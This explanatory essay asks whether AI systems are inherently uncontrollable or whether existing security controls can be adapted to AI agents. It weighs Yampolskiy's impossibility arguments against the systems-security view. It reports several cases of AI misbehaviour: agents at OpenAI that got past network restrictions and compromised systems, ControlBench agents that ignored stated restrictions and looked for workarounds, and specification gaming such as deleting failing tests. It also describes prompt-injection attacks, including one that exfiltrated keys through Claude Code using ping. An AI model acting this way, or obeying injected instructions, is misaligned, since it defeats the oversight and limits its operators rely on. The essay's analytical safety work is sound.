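# Whether AI Systems Are Inherently Uncontrollable, and Whether Existing Security Controls Can Be Adapted to Them

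## AI agents, security controls and the two views

Specialists disagree about whether AI systems can be controlled, meaning kept within limits that people choose. Some researchers hold that no method could do this for a sufficiently capable AI. Many computer security specialists see AI systems as a new and awkward kind of software, and think they can adapt the protections they already use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion also varies greatly on how likely AI systems are to one day operate outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain.

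### What an AI agent is

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, and its behaviour usually comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the current argument concerns large language models, which, on their own, can only produce text. They do this by continuing a given text piece by piece, so when the text is a question, the continuation is an answer.

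An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. Its working description, which is close to common usage, is a system that works towards a goal for its user and calls on outside tools to achieve it.

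In an AI agent, ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding or a harness, gives the model a task and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, for example to open a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The US standards institute NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding that equips it with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents that pass work to one another, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

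Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so they can trace a wrong payslip to a line in the payroll program. The language model behind an AI agent instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs look right. With present methods, researchers mostly cannot predict from those numbers what the model will do with an unfamiliar input. The same request can also lead to different actions on different days.

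People also give agents their tasks in plain language, which matters for security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, contrasts agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its maker can work out in advance which permissions it needs and ask for them at installation. An agent's user may type a quite different request each time, and the access the agent needs changes with it.

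Plain language also allows prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI model reads so that the model follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for interview.

Two kinds of organisation, developers and deployers, have most of the influence over how an agent behaves. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and release AI models. Deployers use a model or agent in their own work or products. Under the Frontier Model Forum's division of responsibilities, developers make models harder to manipulate and anticipate how customers will use them, while deployers restrict what an agent can access, monitor it for unusual behaviour and keep records. Users also have influence, because they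 often decide which permissions to grant the agent.

Developers also work on alignment, which means shaping a model so that its aims and behaviour fit what people want. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the emphasis currently tends to be on behaviour. A deployer can do little about alignment beyond choosing whose model to buy, but it has much more control over what the agent can access.

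### A coding agent and what could go wrong

A software company might deploy a coding agent, which it runs on its own machines while paying the model's developer for access to the model. The agent can read the code base (all the source code of the company's products), install packages (software that other programmers publish for reuse) and send email. An engineer asks it to move the payment module to the new version of its encryption library and get the tests passing. The agent reads the relevant code, downloads the library from a public registry, edits the code and runs the tests, which are programs that check whether the code still works. It then emails a summary to a colleague for review.

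An outside attacker may be able to steal from this company without breaking in, by planting text where the coding agent will read it. For example, a package's documentation could contain an instruction to collect the access keys stored beside the code and email them to the attacker. The agent has all three parts of what security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", the combination that makes such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

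*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack that exploited this weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out with ping, a routine network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping.

Attackers can also publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a legitimate one and wait for an agent to install it. Or they can tamper with training data, so that a model already has a fault when the company receives it.

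Ordinary mistakes can do as much damage. Language models sometimes fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and they misread ambiguous requests, as people do. The coding agent might mistake the live customer database for a disposable test copy and erase it, or email an unreleased design to a customer who shares a first name with the reviewer.

An agent can also cause harm when it understands its task well enough but pursues it in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. A coding agent told to get the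 tests passing could delete the tests that fail. If the company's network blocks a package it needs, it could also look for a way around the block.

Something like the last case happened in 2026, on a much larger scale. Agents in internal training and evaluation runs at OpenAI, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, used a shared service for fetching packages to get past network restrictions. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. In January of that year, NIST had already listed this type of risk alongside attacks and planted faults, saying that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten security by pursuing misaligned objectives.

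These causes can be hard for the company to tell apart. If an agent emails access keys to someone outside the company, it may have followed a hidden instruction, attached the wrong file, or decided that an outside expert could fix a problem faster with the keys.

### Security controls

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm in a computer system. The basic controls are much older than AI agents. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends all the controls below.

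- Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access that the task requires. For the payment job, the coding agent gets the payment module and not the payroll records, and its email account can write only to colleagues.
- Isolation puts a barrier between the agent and everything it has no need to affect. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, on a copy of the code and with no connection to the customer database. If it wrecks the copy, the company makes another.
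- Monitoring is keeping a record of what the agent does and raising an alarm when something looks wrong, say when it opens the file of access keys during a job that has nothing to do with them. The agent itself should have no means of altering the record.
- Some actions should wait for approval by a person, chiefly those that are costly or hard to undo. Before the agent deletes data or writes to an outside address, an engineer has to agree. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need this step; the guidance warns against leaving that decision to the agent.
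- Incident response is the plan for the day when the other measures fail. The company cuts off the agent's access, cancels the exposed keys, restores an earlier version of the code and works out from the logs what happened.

None of these controls is fully reliable. People who see many approval requests start clicking through them, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and then the approval step gives an illusion of oversight. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can email only colleagues cannot answer a customer's bug report.

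Security specialists expect such leaks, because ordinary security aims only for acceptable risk. A bank keeps its card network open despite some fraud, because stopping the last of it would cost more than the fraud does and would turn away honest customers. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes the same approach to prompt injection. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent it. He advises reducing how often attacks succeed and how much damage they can do, and keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

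For now, the six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company with a coding agent has to decide for itself which risks to accept. It might accept a small chance that some unreleased code leaks, but keep customers' card numbers off the agent's machine altogether. This reasoning assumes that the company can survive and repair any failures.

### The two views

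Inherent uncontrollability is the claim that no possible method could keep a sufficiently capable AI under control, because of what such a system is. One of its leading advocates is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled and can at best be "Safer AI", never completely safe. A security engineer could say the same of any software, but Yampolskiy adds that there is no partial safety when the survival of humanity is at stake. He grants that a simple tic-tac-toe player is fully controllable, and concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence (an AI more capable than people) that repeatedly improves itself. His reasons, which he and a co-author summarize in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, concern whether people could explain,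 predict and verify what such a system does. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he urged a turn towards narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

The extension view holds that AI mainly adds speed, scale and entry points to known security problems, so existing controls can be adapted to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this position, and its central proposal is to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, so that the surrounding system blocks a prohibited action whether it results from an attack, an error or a misaligned aim. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly assumes that an agent's protections should hold even when someone has manipulated its model, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. The six agencies also call AI systems "fundamentally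 IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within established security frameworks. Few people who hold this view think existing controls are sufficient without changes. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents to NIST that the fundamental principles remain relevant but need adaptation for agents. The extension view also has a narrower subject than Yampolskiy's, at least as presented by Google's researchers and their colleagues, who expressly leave aside broader questions of existential risk.

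Which view people accept affects where they direct money, staff and political attention. Anyone persuaded by Yampolskiy will want to use law, liability, purchasing, investment or public pressure to influence developers before they build a system that no control could contain. People who accept the extension view will put more of those resources into the controls around each agent, which the company with the coding agent can start on without waiting for a developer or a government to act.

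## How the two questions differ, and what control means

The first question is whether any method could keep a superintelligence under control. The second is whether a company can adapt its existing permissions, sandboxes and logs to a coding agent. People can easily mistake evidence on one for an answer to the other. The questions differ in the kind of possibility they concern, the methods and systems they cover, the standard of success, and the evidence that could settle them.

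### Five differences

Modality is the difference between what is impossible in principle and what is only hard in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two journeys that illustrate it. Travelling faster than light is physically impossible. For most of history nobody could travel to the Moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century that had become a realistic goal.

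People call a problem impossible both when it has been proved to have no solution and when they can't see one. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who admitted that whenever he had called something impossible, he had only meant that he could see no way to do it. Yampolskiy wants a mathematical proof from stated assumptions. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that AI control is solvable but won't be solved in time than that it has no solution. He said he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing.

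The questions also cover different methods. Inherent uncontrollability is a claim about every possible method, including those not yet invented, so one working method would refute it. The extension view concerns a fairly short list of existing methods. If hidden instructions get past the company's email filter, the company learns something about that filter, a little about filters in general and almost nothing about methods not yet invented. Conversely, a researcher may be right that some future technique would control these agents, but the company can't install it this year.

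The two questions also concern different systems. Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case because, he argues, anyone who could control it could also control simpler systems. But if the hardest case has no solution, that would not tell us whether a coding agent can be controlled. Similarly, tomorrow's weather forecast is useful even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year. Yampolskiy leaves the easy and average cases to future work.

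The standard of success may matter most. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that "complete control", which he defines as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. Chin and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has absolute control of anything, since no process runs without faults or can counter every possible disturbance. Engineers routinely set lower targets, such as 95% uptime, which allows equipment to be out of action for an average of 72 minutes a day.

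Requiring control to be permanent raises the standard further. Suppose a safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, independently of other years. It has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, which would satisfy most companies, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Finally, different evidence bears on each question. Only a proof could establish that every possible method fails, so supporters of inherent uncontrollability cite results such as the one in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) on whether an algorithm could determine that an AI would do harm. Such a proof gives no failure rate. The company needs tests and reports of past incidents to learn how often attackers will fool its agent and how much they could take. A month of simulated attacks might show that hidden instructions work twice in a thousand attempts.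 The company can act on that figure, but no number of such tests would show that control is impossible, or that it will last.

### Four combinations of answers

Because the questions differ this much, all four combinations of yes and no answers are consistent.

Someone could think that controls work on present agents but will fail on superhuman ones. That person would put the coding agent in a sandbox today and campaign against building superintelligence. Yampolskiy is close to this position. He groups restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as capability control, and considers them at best temporary measures against a superintelligence. But in his 2020 paper he also allows that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that the result could be very beneficial and only moderately risky.

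Another view is that control is possible, but only with methods that security specialists do not yet have. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), for example, in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, find present safeguards inadequate for agents and propose a new architecture, which they describe as a design target and not a finished system. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives a similarly hopeful account of the mathematics that engineers use to control machines. It compares AI to aviation before the Wright brothers had worked out how to balance and steer, and acknowledges that most of the necessary tools are still missing.

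An optimist about both questions would say that a permission check outside the model blocks a forbidden action however clever the model is. More capable models would then need better-built checks, but not a different kind of protection. This argument goes further than *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which leaves existential risk aside. It also assumes that builders leave no flaw a more capable system could find, and that people keep permissions narrow. Both assumptions are easy to doubt. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure to broaden permissions.

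A pessimist about both questions would say that adapted controls already fail on today's agents, because models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's, and that no future method will fix this. This person would keep agents away from anything important now and oppose more capable ones.

The answers to the two questions are independent only if the second question is about present agents. If someone adapted existing controls to keep a superintelligence under perfect and permanent control, the claim that AI systems are inherently uncontrollable would be false.

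### What it means to control a system

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "control." Yampolskiy's 2020 paper distinguishes four types of control using the example of someone in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
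- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order at all. It stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The coding agent's behavior would also depend on the type of control. If an engineer told it to get the tests passing, it might delete the failing tests under explicit control. Under implicit control, it would repair the code. Under aligned control, it might also report that one of the tests was wrong, since the engineer presumably wants software that works. Under delegated control, it might decide that the company would be better off without a payment module and start removing it.

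The machine supplies more of the judgement at each step from explicit to delegated control. Yampolskiy sees this as a trade-off between control and safety, because literal obedience is dangerous, while a machine that acts on its own opinion of what is good for people has taken control from them. He accepts that people could settle for something in between, but denies that any type of control guarantees both safety and control. The trade-off looks much less worrying if no guarantee is required. For example, most passengers would be happy with a car somewhere between implicit and aligned control, even if it occasionally chose the wrong place to stop.

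All four types concern how a system responds to people's wishes. A security engineer also has to think about a system that responds badly or not at all, and so needs to treat steering, limiting and stopping it as separate powers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists three similar powers, defining loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

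People can have one of these powers over a system without having the others. Nobody can steer or stop a firework once it is lit, but an organiser can limit what it hits by choosing an empty field. Steering the coding agent means giving it instructions, which works only if the model interprets them well. Limiting it means using permissions and a sandbox, which ordinary software enforces whether or not the model follows its instructions. Stopping it means ending the program, which is too late if the agent has already emailed the access keys to a stranger. The two sides fail to address each other's arguments partly because the extension view relies heavily on limiting, whereas the example of the car is entirely about steering.

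People can formally have all these powers and still not use them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand how a system reaches its decisions and can intervene effectively, and that someone can trace responsibility for the outcome. Liu and Xu would match human authority to the risk. An AI system could handle data entry alone and propose content moderation decisions under human supervision, but it should only assist with surgery or weapons.

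An embarrassment at Starbucks Korea shows what can happen without that understanding. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that, according to the company's investigation, staff had allegedly used an AI tool to write the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

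Engineers also use the word in a mathematical sense. In control theory, a system is controllable if an input signal can move it through its whole range of possible states. *Controllable AI* applies this idea to models that generate text or images, treating them as systems whose state changes step by step and which engineers can push towards a chosen result. Failing this test is not necessarily alarming. For example, a pendulum that nobody can reach is uncontrollable in this sense, but it still comes to rest.

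Controlling one system is also different from controlling a technology. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper reprints another writer's short argument that the "global control problem", the task of preventing every advanced AI from escaping human control, has no solution. In the first version of the argument, someone proves an AI program safe, but someone else removes its safety features and distributes the altered program so widely that nobody can recall it. In the second, a rival independently develops an equally capable program without safeguards and distributes that.

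Both versions start from a safe program, so they give no reason to think that any particular AI is uncontrollable. The difficulty comes from what other people might do. The original presents its argument as a theorem, but it shows only that someone could defeat global control if nothing prevented the copying, the rival project or the distribution. Laws and security measures might prevent some of these. For instance, a developer that keeps its model secret makes copying harder but does nothing to prevent a rival project.

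### Containment without control

Containment means keeping a system's effects inside a boundary, whatever the system tries to do. A laboratory freezer can contain smallpox samples even though a virus can't follow instructions. An AI agent that follows instructions is under control, at least while it keeps following them, but it isn't contained if it has an open internet connection.

The distinction matters in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that responders first contain a runaway AI by targeting the infrastructure it depends on. They don't have to destroy it at this stage, as long as it can no longer operate freely. This advice applies when regaining control is extremely costly but possible. When it is impossible, emergency response cannot help, and the paper turns to resilience, meaning preparations that reduce the harm. *The Singapore Consensus on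 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier edition of the document introduced above, also treats containment as a separate research challenge from monitoring a system and intervening when it misbehaves.

Some well-known impossibility results use "containment" differently. Haider's title is about containment, but she argues against the possibility of complete control, which includes prediction. The Max Planck Society's summary of the work by Alfonseca and colleagues, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, describes their "containment problem" as determining whether an AI would produce harm, which no single algorithm can do. Containment in the ordinary sense doesn't require prediction, since a wall holds a prisoner whether or not the guards can predict what he will do.

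However, prediction becomes necessary again when the contained system has to be useful. The coding agent can wreck its sandbox without hurting anyone, but the company wants to use the edited code, so someone has to decide whether that code is safe. Useful agents also need resources from outside the sandbox, and any connection that provides them is a possible way out, as the package service was in the 2026 escape at OpenAI. Perfectly sealing the sandbox would avoid both problems but make the agent useless.

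### Two definitions from 2026

Chin and colleagues complain that people discuss loss of control at length without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but would not come about by themselves, and to achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise anyway.

They list four requirements for control, and heating an office illustrates the first three. Someone must be able to choose a temperature and change it later. The system needs a control loop, in which a thermometer senses the temperature, a thermostat decides what to do and a heater acts. It also needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) for enough capacity to handle the conditions it meets. A heater that cannot cope with a blizzard lacks it. Finally,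 the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, which is rarely a problem with thermostats but can be with employees. If a delivery driver steals a truck full of parcels, control passes from the company to the driver.

On this account, control always belongs to someone and concerns a particular goal. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI, which could happen even if the AI never resisted anyone.

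Li and colleagues define controllability as a property of the AI system. A controllable system is one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that works normally when they do not intervene. They set out five requirements, which would apply to the coding agent as follows.

- Authority: an order from the security team outranks the task that the engineer set.
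- Interruptibility: an order to stop takes effect in time, and the agent cannot carry on by another route or hand the work to a sub-agent.
- Runtime enforceability: something blocks forbidden actions while the agent is working. Training that makes such actions less likely is not enough.
- Persistence: a restriction still holds after thousands of further steps, and after the agent has read text that contradicts it.
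- Auditability: logs allow people to check afterwards what the agent did and who intervened.

Li and colleagues built a test called ControlBench to see how far existing agents fall short. Its 900 high-risk tasks are spread evenly over six categories, such as tampering with software supply chains and keeping unauthorised access to a system. Each task includes a safety restriction and an action that the restriction forbids. They tested agents built with OpenClaw software and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded. The agents went ahead despite the restriction in 63% of cases. Adding publicly available safety extensions reduced this to 58%, and a system that automatically selected the agent's skills reduced it to 59%. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the rate stayed at 90% or more with or without these additions. Often the agents acknowledged the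 restriction and then looked for another way to make progress.

These are poor results, but they do not mean that agents ignore restrictions in 63% of ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the tasks using techniques for tricking models and selected them to be difficult. The restrictions were also part of the task text, so the figures mainly show that a written restriction is a weak control. None of the three set-ups had the full runtime control that the researchers recommend. Supporters of the extension view would expect roughly this outcome, since they say that limits should not depend on the model's obedience.

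An AI system can count as controlled under one definition but not the other. The payment company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service staff with an AI assistant and reported that it did the work of 700 people. According to Chin and colleagues, service then deteriorated badly in unusual cases and the company had to start rehiring. Klarna had lost some control over the quality of its service, even if the assistant would have stopped immediately when told to. By contrast, a coding agent might ignore every order to stop while working on a disposable copy of the code. It would not be under control by Li and colleagues' definition, but the company using it could throw away the copy, try again and still achieve its goal.

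The five requirements are more useful to a company choosing an agent, because the company can test them one by one. The broader definition is better for noticing harms that do not involve disobedience, but under it, almost any disappointment counts as some loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and include people missing trains as a loss of control.

Official definitions of losing control, several of which Stix and colleagues compare, vary nearly as much. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover the coding agent emailing the wrong file. In cybersecurity, the phrase can refer to unauthorised access to personal data, with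 no AI involved. Whether the 2026 escapes were losses of control therefore depends partly on the definition.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. The scale is useful for planning because it gives a misdirected email and human extinction different names. It fits Yampolskiy's concern less well. He points out that losing control to AI need not be a catastrophe and may only mean that a superintelligence decides everything. A comfortable life under such a system has no obvious place on a scale of harm, and Stix and colleagues explicitly exclude human disempowerment from their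 study.

### A dog, an employee, a worm and a corporation

People already live with many things that they cannot fully control, and these make a good test of the definitions.

A trained dog fails the strictest standard because no owner can fully predict what it will do. It also fails the persistence requirement whenever a distraction makes it forget an order to stay. Owners therefore add a lead, which works whether or not the dog cooperates. Chin and colleagues use the example of a shepherd, who can move a flock with a dog without directing each sheep, to show that control at one level does not require control at every level below it. Most people find dogs acceptable because one dog can do only limited damage and the owner usually has to pay for it.

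An employee understands instructions much better than a dog but is harder to restrain physically. Chin and colleagues note that a delivery company cannot decide every movement its drivers make, so it relies on rules and incentives. These can go wrong. If the company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Employees also sometimes refuse orders, often rightly. Few people would want an accountant who falsified the books on request, so complete authority over a subordinate may not be desirable even when it is possible. Employers manage these problems tolerably well, partly because employees work at human speed and can lose their jobs or go to prison. It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI agent.

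A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Unlike a dog or an employee, it can be entirely predictable, because analysts can often work out from its code what it will do. But once a worm has spread, its author may be unable to steer it or call it back, and nobody can find and delete every copy. An administrator can still disconnect an infected machine and clean it, so each copy is controllable even though the worm as a whole is not. This difference between one system and a technology does not depend on the worm being intelligent. Worms can do serious harm. Chin and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which physically damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Organisations mostly keep the problem to a tolerable level by fixing vulnerable software, isolating infected machines and restoring data from backups.

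Of the four, a corporation is most like a superhuman system, because it can do things no individual could and can outlive all its members. Its owners can steer it, regulators can limit it and courts can close it down. Steering often goes wrong in familiar ways. For example, the bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing staff so hard to increase the number of accounts per customer that they opened fake ones. Stopping a corporation can be even harder. The authorities may have the legal power to close a very large bank, but closing it could do more damage than leaving it open.

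After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators responded by requiring the most important banks to have more capacity to absorb losses and to be easier to wind down. This was meant to make stopping a bank affordable, though it did not make banks predictable or obedient. People disagree politically about whether society manages corporations acceptably, but even those who think it does a terrible job rarely conclude that no possible law could help.

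Dogs, employees, worms and corporations are all uncontrollable by a perfect standard, so failing that standard doesn't make a superintelligence special. Chin and colleagues suggest asking whether failures are recoverable. With these four, they mostly have been, and people repair the damage, change the rules and try again. Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence differs in exactly this respect. He repeats a warning that humanity may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

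## The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled permanently

The warning that humanity may get only one attempt is part of Yampolskiy's longer argument that nobody can keep a superintelligence safe permanently. His 2022 paper collects limits on what people can know about such a system. On the Lex Fridman podcast, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

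Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, broke the interview version into eight premises. They used several language models to extract arguments from the podcast's transcripts, and two doctoral students who checked 200 of the extracted arguments accepted 196 without reservation. Together, the paper and the interview give roughly this argument:

1. To keep a system under control, people must be able to explain, predict and verify what it does.
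2. With a superintelligence, they can do none of these completely.
3. A superintelligence keeps changing, because it learns, rewrites itself and meets new situations and hostile people.
4. Guaranteeing its safety would therefore mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has ever managed that with complex software.
5. A single failure could be final.
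6. So permanent safety is impossible, like perpetual motion.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

By Yampolskiy's standard, an explanation must be both 100% accurate and fully comprehensible to people, and a prediction must precisely and consistently identify the specific actions a system will take.

He offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

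This shows at most that nobody can predict every decision, and control rarely requires that. An ordinary chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, but can predict that it will win. The player can also be sure that it will not move a piece off the board, because the software accepts only legal moves. Yampolskiy grants that people may still make statistical predictions that beat guesswork, but adds that the limit is most severe for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar territory. This is a fair reply, since a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a situation with no precedent. It is a reason for low confidence, but it does not show that control is impossible.

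His argument about explanation has a similar gap, because control does not always require full understanding. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so some minds have too many states for any person to understand fully. But nobody can follow every molecule of steam in a boiler either, and engineers still control the boiler by watching its pressure.

A theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to support his argument. It holds that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. In their summary of the paper, von Wendt and Ellen infer that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But a model can leave out nearly everything, as a pressure gauge does. The difficulty is that nobody yet knows which details of a superintelligence are safe to leave out.

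Yampolskiy's argument is stronger on verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Even a mathematical proof about a program depends on assumptions about the hardware and the world, and the people checking it can make mistakes. He also draws on halting-problem proofs, though these concern a different kind of limit. Most engineers would agree with this and ask how much doubt remains. He answers that any doubt is too much when human extinction is possible. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and people can reject it without disputing what he says about verification.

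He also offers a proof that does not depend on complexity. Suppose an AI under explicit control, meaning that it obeys orders literally, is ordered to "Disobey!" It disobeys whether or not it follows the order, so it cannot obey every possible order. A reader of the summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that this is mostly about words, and that the paper addresses two extreme kinds of control and then only asserts that nothing in between can work. The objection seems right. If a company's coding agent stops when told to, the company loses nothing important when the agent cannot obey a paradoxical order.

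### Change, bugs and second chances

Continual change is a more serious problem because it can undo a safeguard that once worked. In the interview, Yampolskiy added that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, where no check of the original program would find them.

Koçak and colleagues contrast his argument with one by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Developers would first build a system as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and then build smarter systems. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety.

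A company can also avoid some changes by continuing to use a version of a model that it has tested, refusing updates and denying the model any means of altering itself. Yampolskiy expects competition to prevent this restraint from lasting, since less restricted systems would tend to outperform restricted ones. He may be right, but the obstacle would then be what other people might do, as with the global control problem.

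The demand for bug-free software is too strong. Most bugs are harmless, and several imperfect safeguards can cover for one another if they fail in different ways. Yampolskiy replies that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. A superintelligence looking for a way out would be an exceptionally good attacker. His more general "Fundamental Thesis of Security" holds that every security system will eventually fail, and that if one has not failed yet, people should "just wait longer". This thesis is less convincing because no observation could count against it.

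The remaining claim is that a failure could be final. LeCun answers that many organisations will build AI systems, so people can use the good ones against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy replies that those precedents all come from mistakes people survived. Koçak and colleagues trace their whole disagreement to three questions: whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. They found no clash of values, as both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

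Being irreversible makes a failure worse but affects its likelihood only indirectly. People usually make technology safer by studying its disasters, but if they cannot recover from the first one, they can learn only from lesser failures and near misses.

### From "never perfect" to "certain to fail"

If all the premises about imperfect knowledge and imperfect software are true, nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but it does not yet follow that control will fail.

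The comparison with perpetual motion hides this gap. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested extensively, and no comparable law forbids a safeguard from lasting. The machine also has to run with no energy from outside, whereas people can go on maintaining a safeguard indefinitely, much as they can keep winding a clock. (Yampolskiy could reply that the people winding this clock understand it less each year.)

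Some simple mathematics shows what the step to certain failure requires. Let pₜ be the chance of a final failure in year t, given that control has lasted until then. The chance that control lasts for n years is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If every pₜ is below 1, this product levels off above zero only when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Otherwise, the chance of lasting safety shrinks towards zero, however small each year's risk is.

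The table gives four examples, all starting from a risk of 0.1% in the first year.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance control lasts 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every ten years | under 0.001% | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Halves every year | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the yearly risk of failure starts at 0.1% and halves each year, the total chance of failure is at most 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on, which never exceeds 0.2%, even over an unlimited time. Control will therefore very probably last, even though every year carries some risk.

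Suppose the risk of failure is 0.1% in the first year, and each later year's risk is 0.1% divided by the number of the year, giving 0.05% in the second year and about 0.033% in the third. These risks keep falling, but too slowly for their total to stay finite, so failure is eventually certain. However, the chance of having avoided failure would not drop to a half until a number of years about 300 digits long had passed, so the eventual certainty of failure may not matter in practice.

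Yampolskiy is probably right that advanced AI cannot be controlled literally forever. If the yearly risk of losing control never falls below some small level, its sum over all years is infinite, and failure eventually becomes almost certain. But humanity faces the same problem without AI, given asteroids and volcanoes. It seems more useful to ask how large the risk from AI would be over the next few centuries, and whether it would be rising or falling.

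There are reasons to expect the yearly risk to fall. Developers can fix the faults that smaller failures reveal and use trusted AI systems to look for flaws in new ones. Perhaps most of the danger lies in the first few years, before people understand what they have built. Still, halving the risk every year would be very demanding, because it would have to fall to about a thousandth of its starting level after ten years and about a millionth after twenty.

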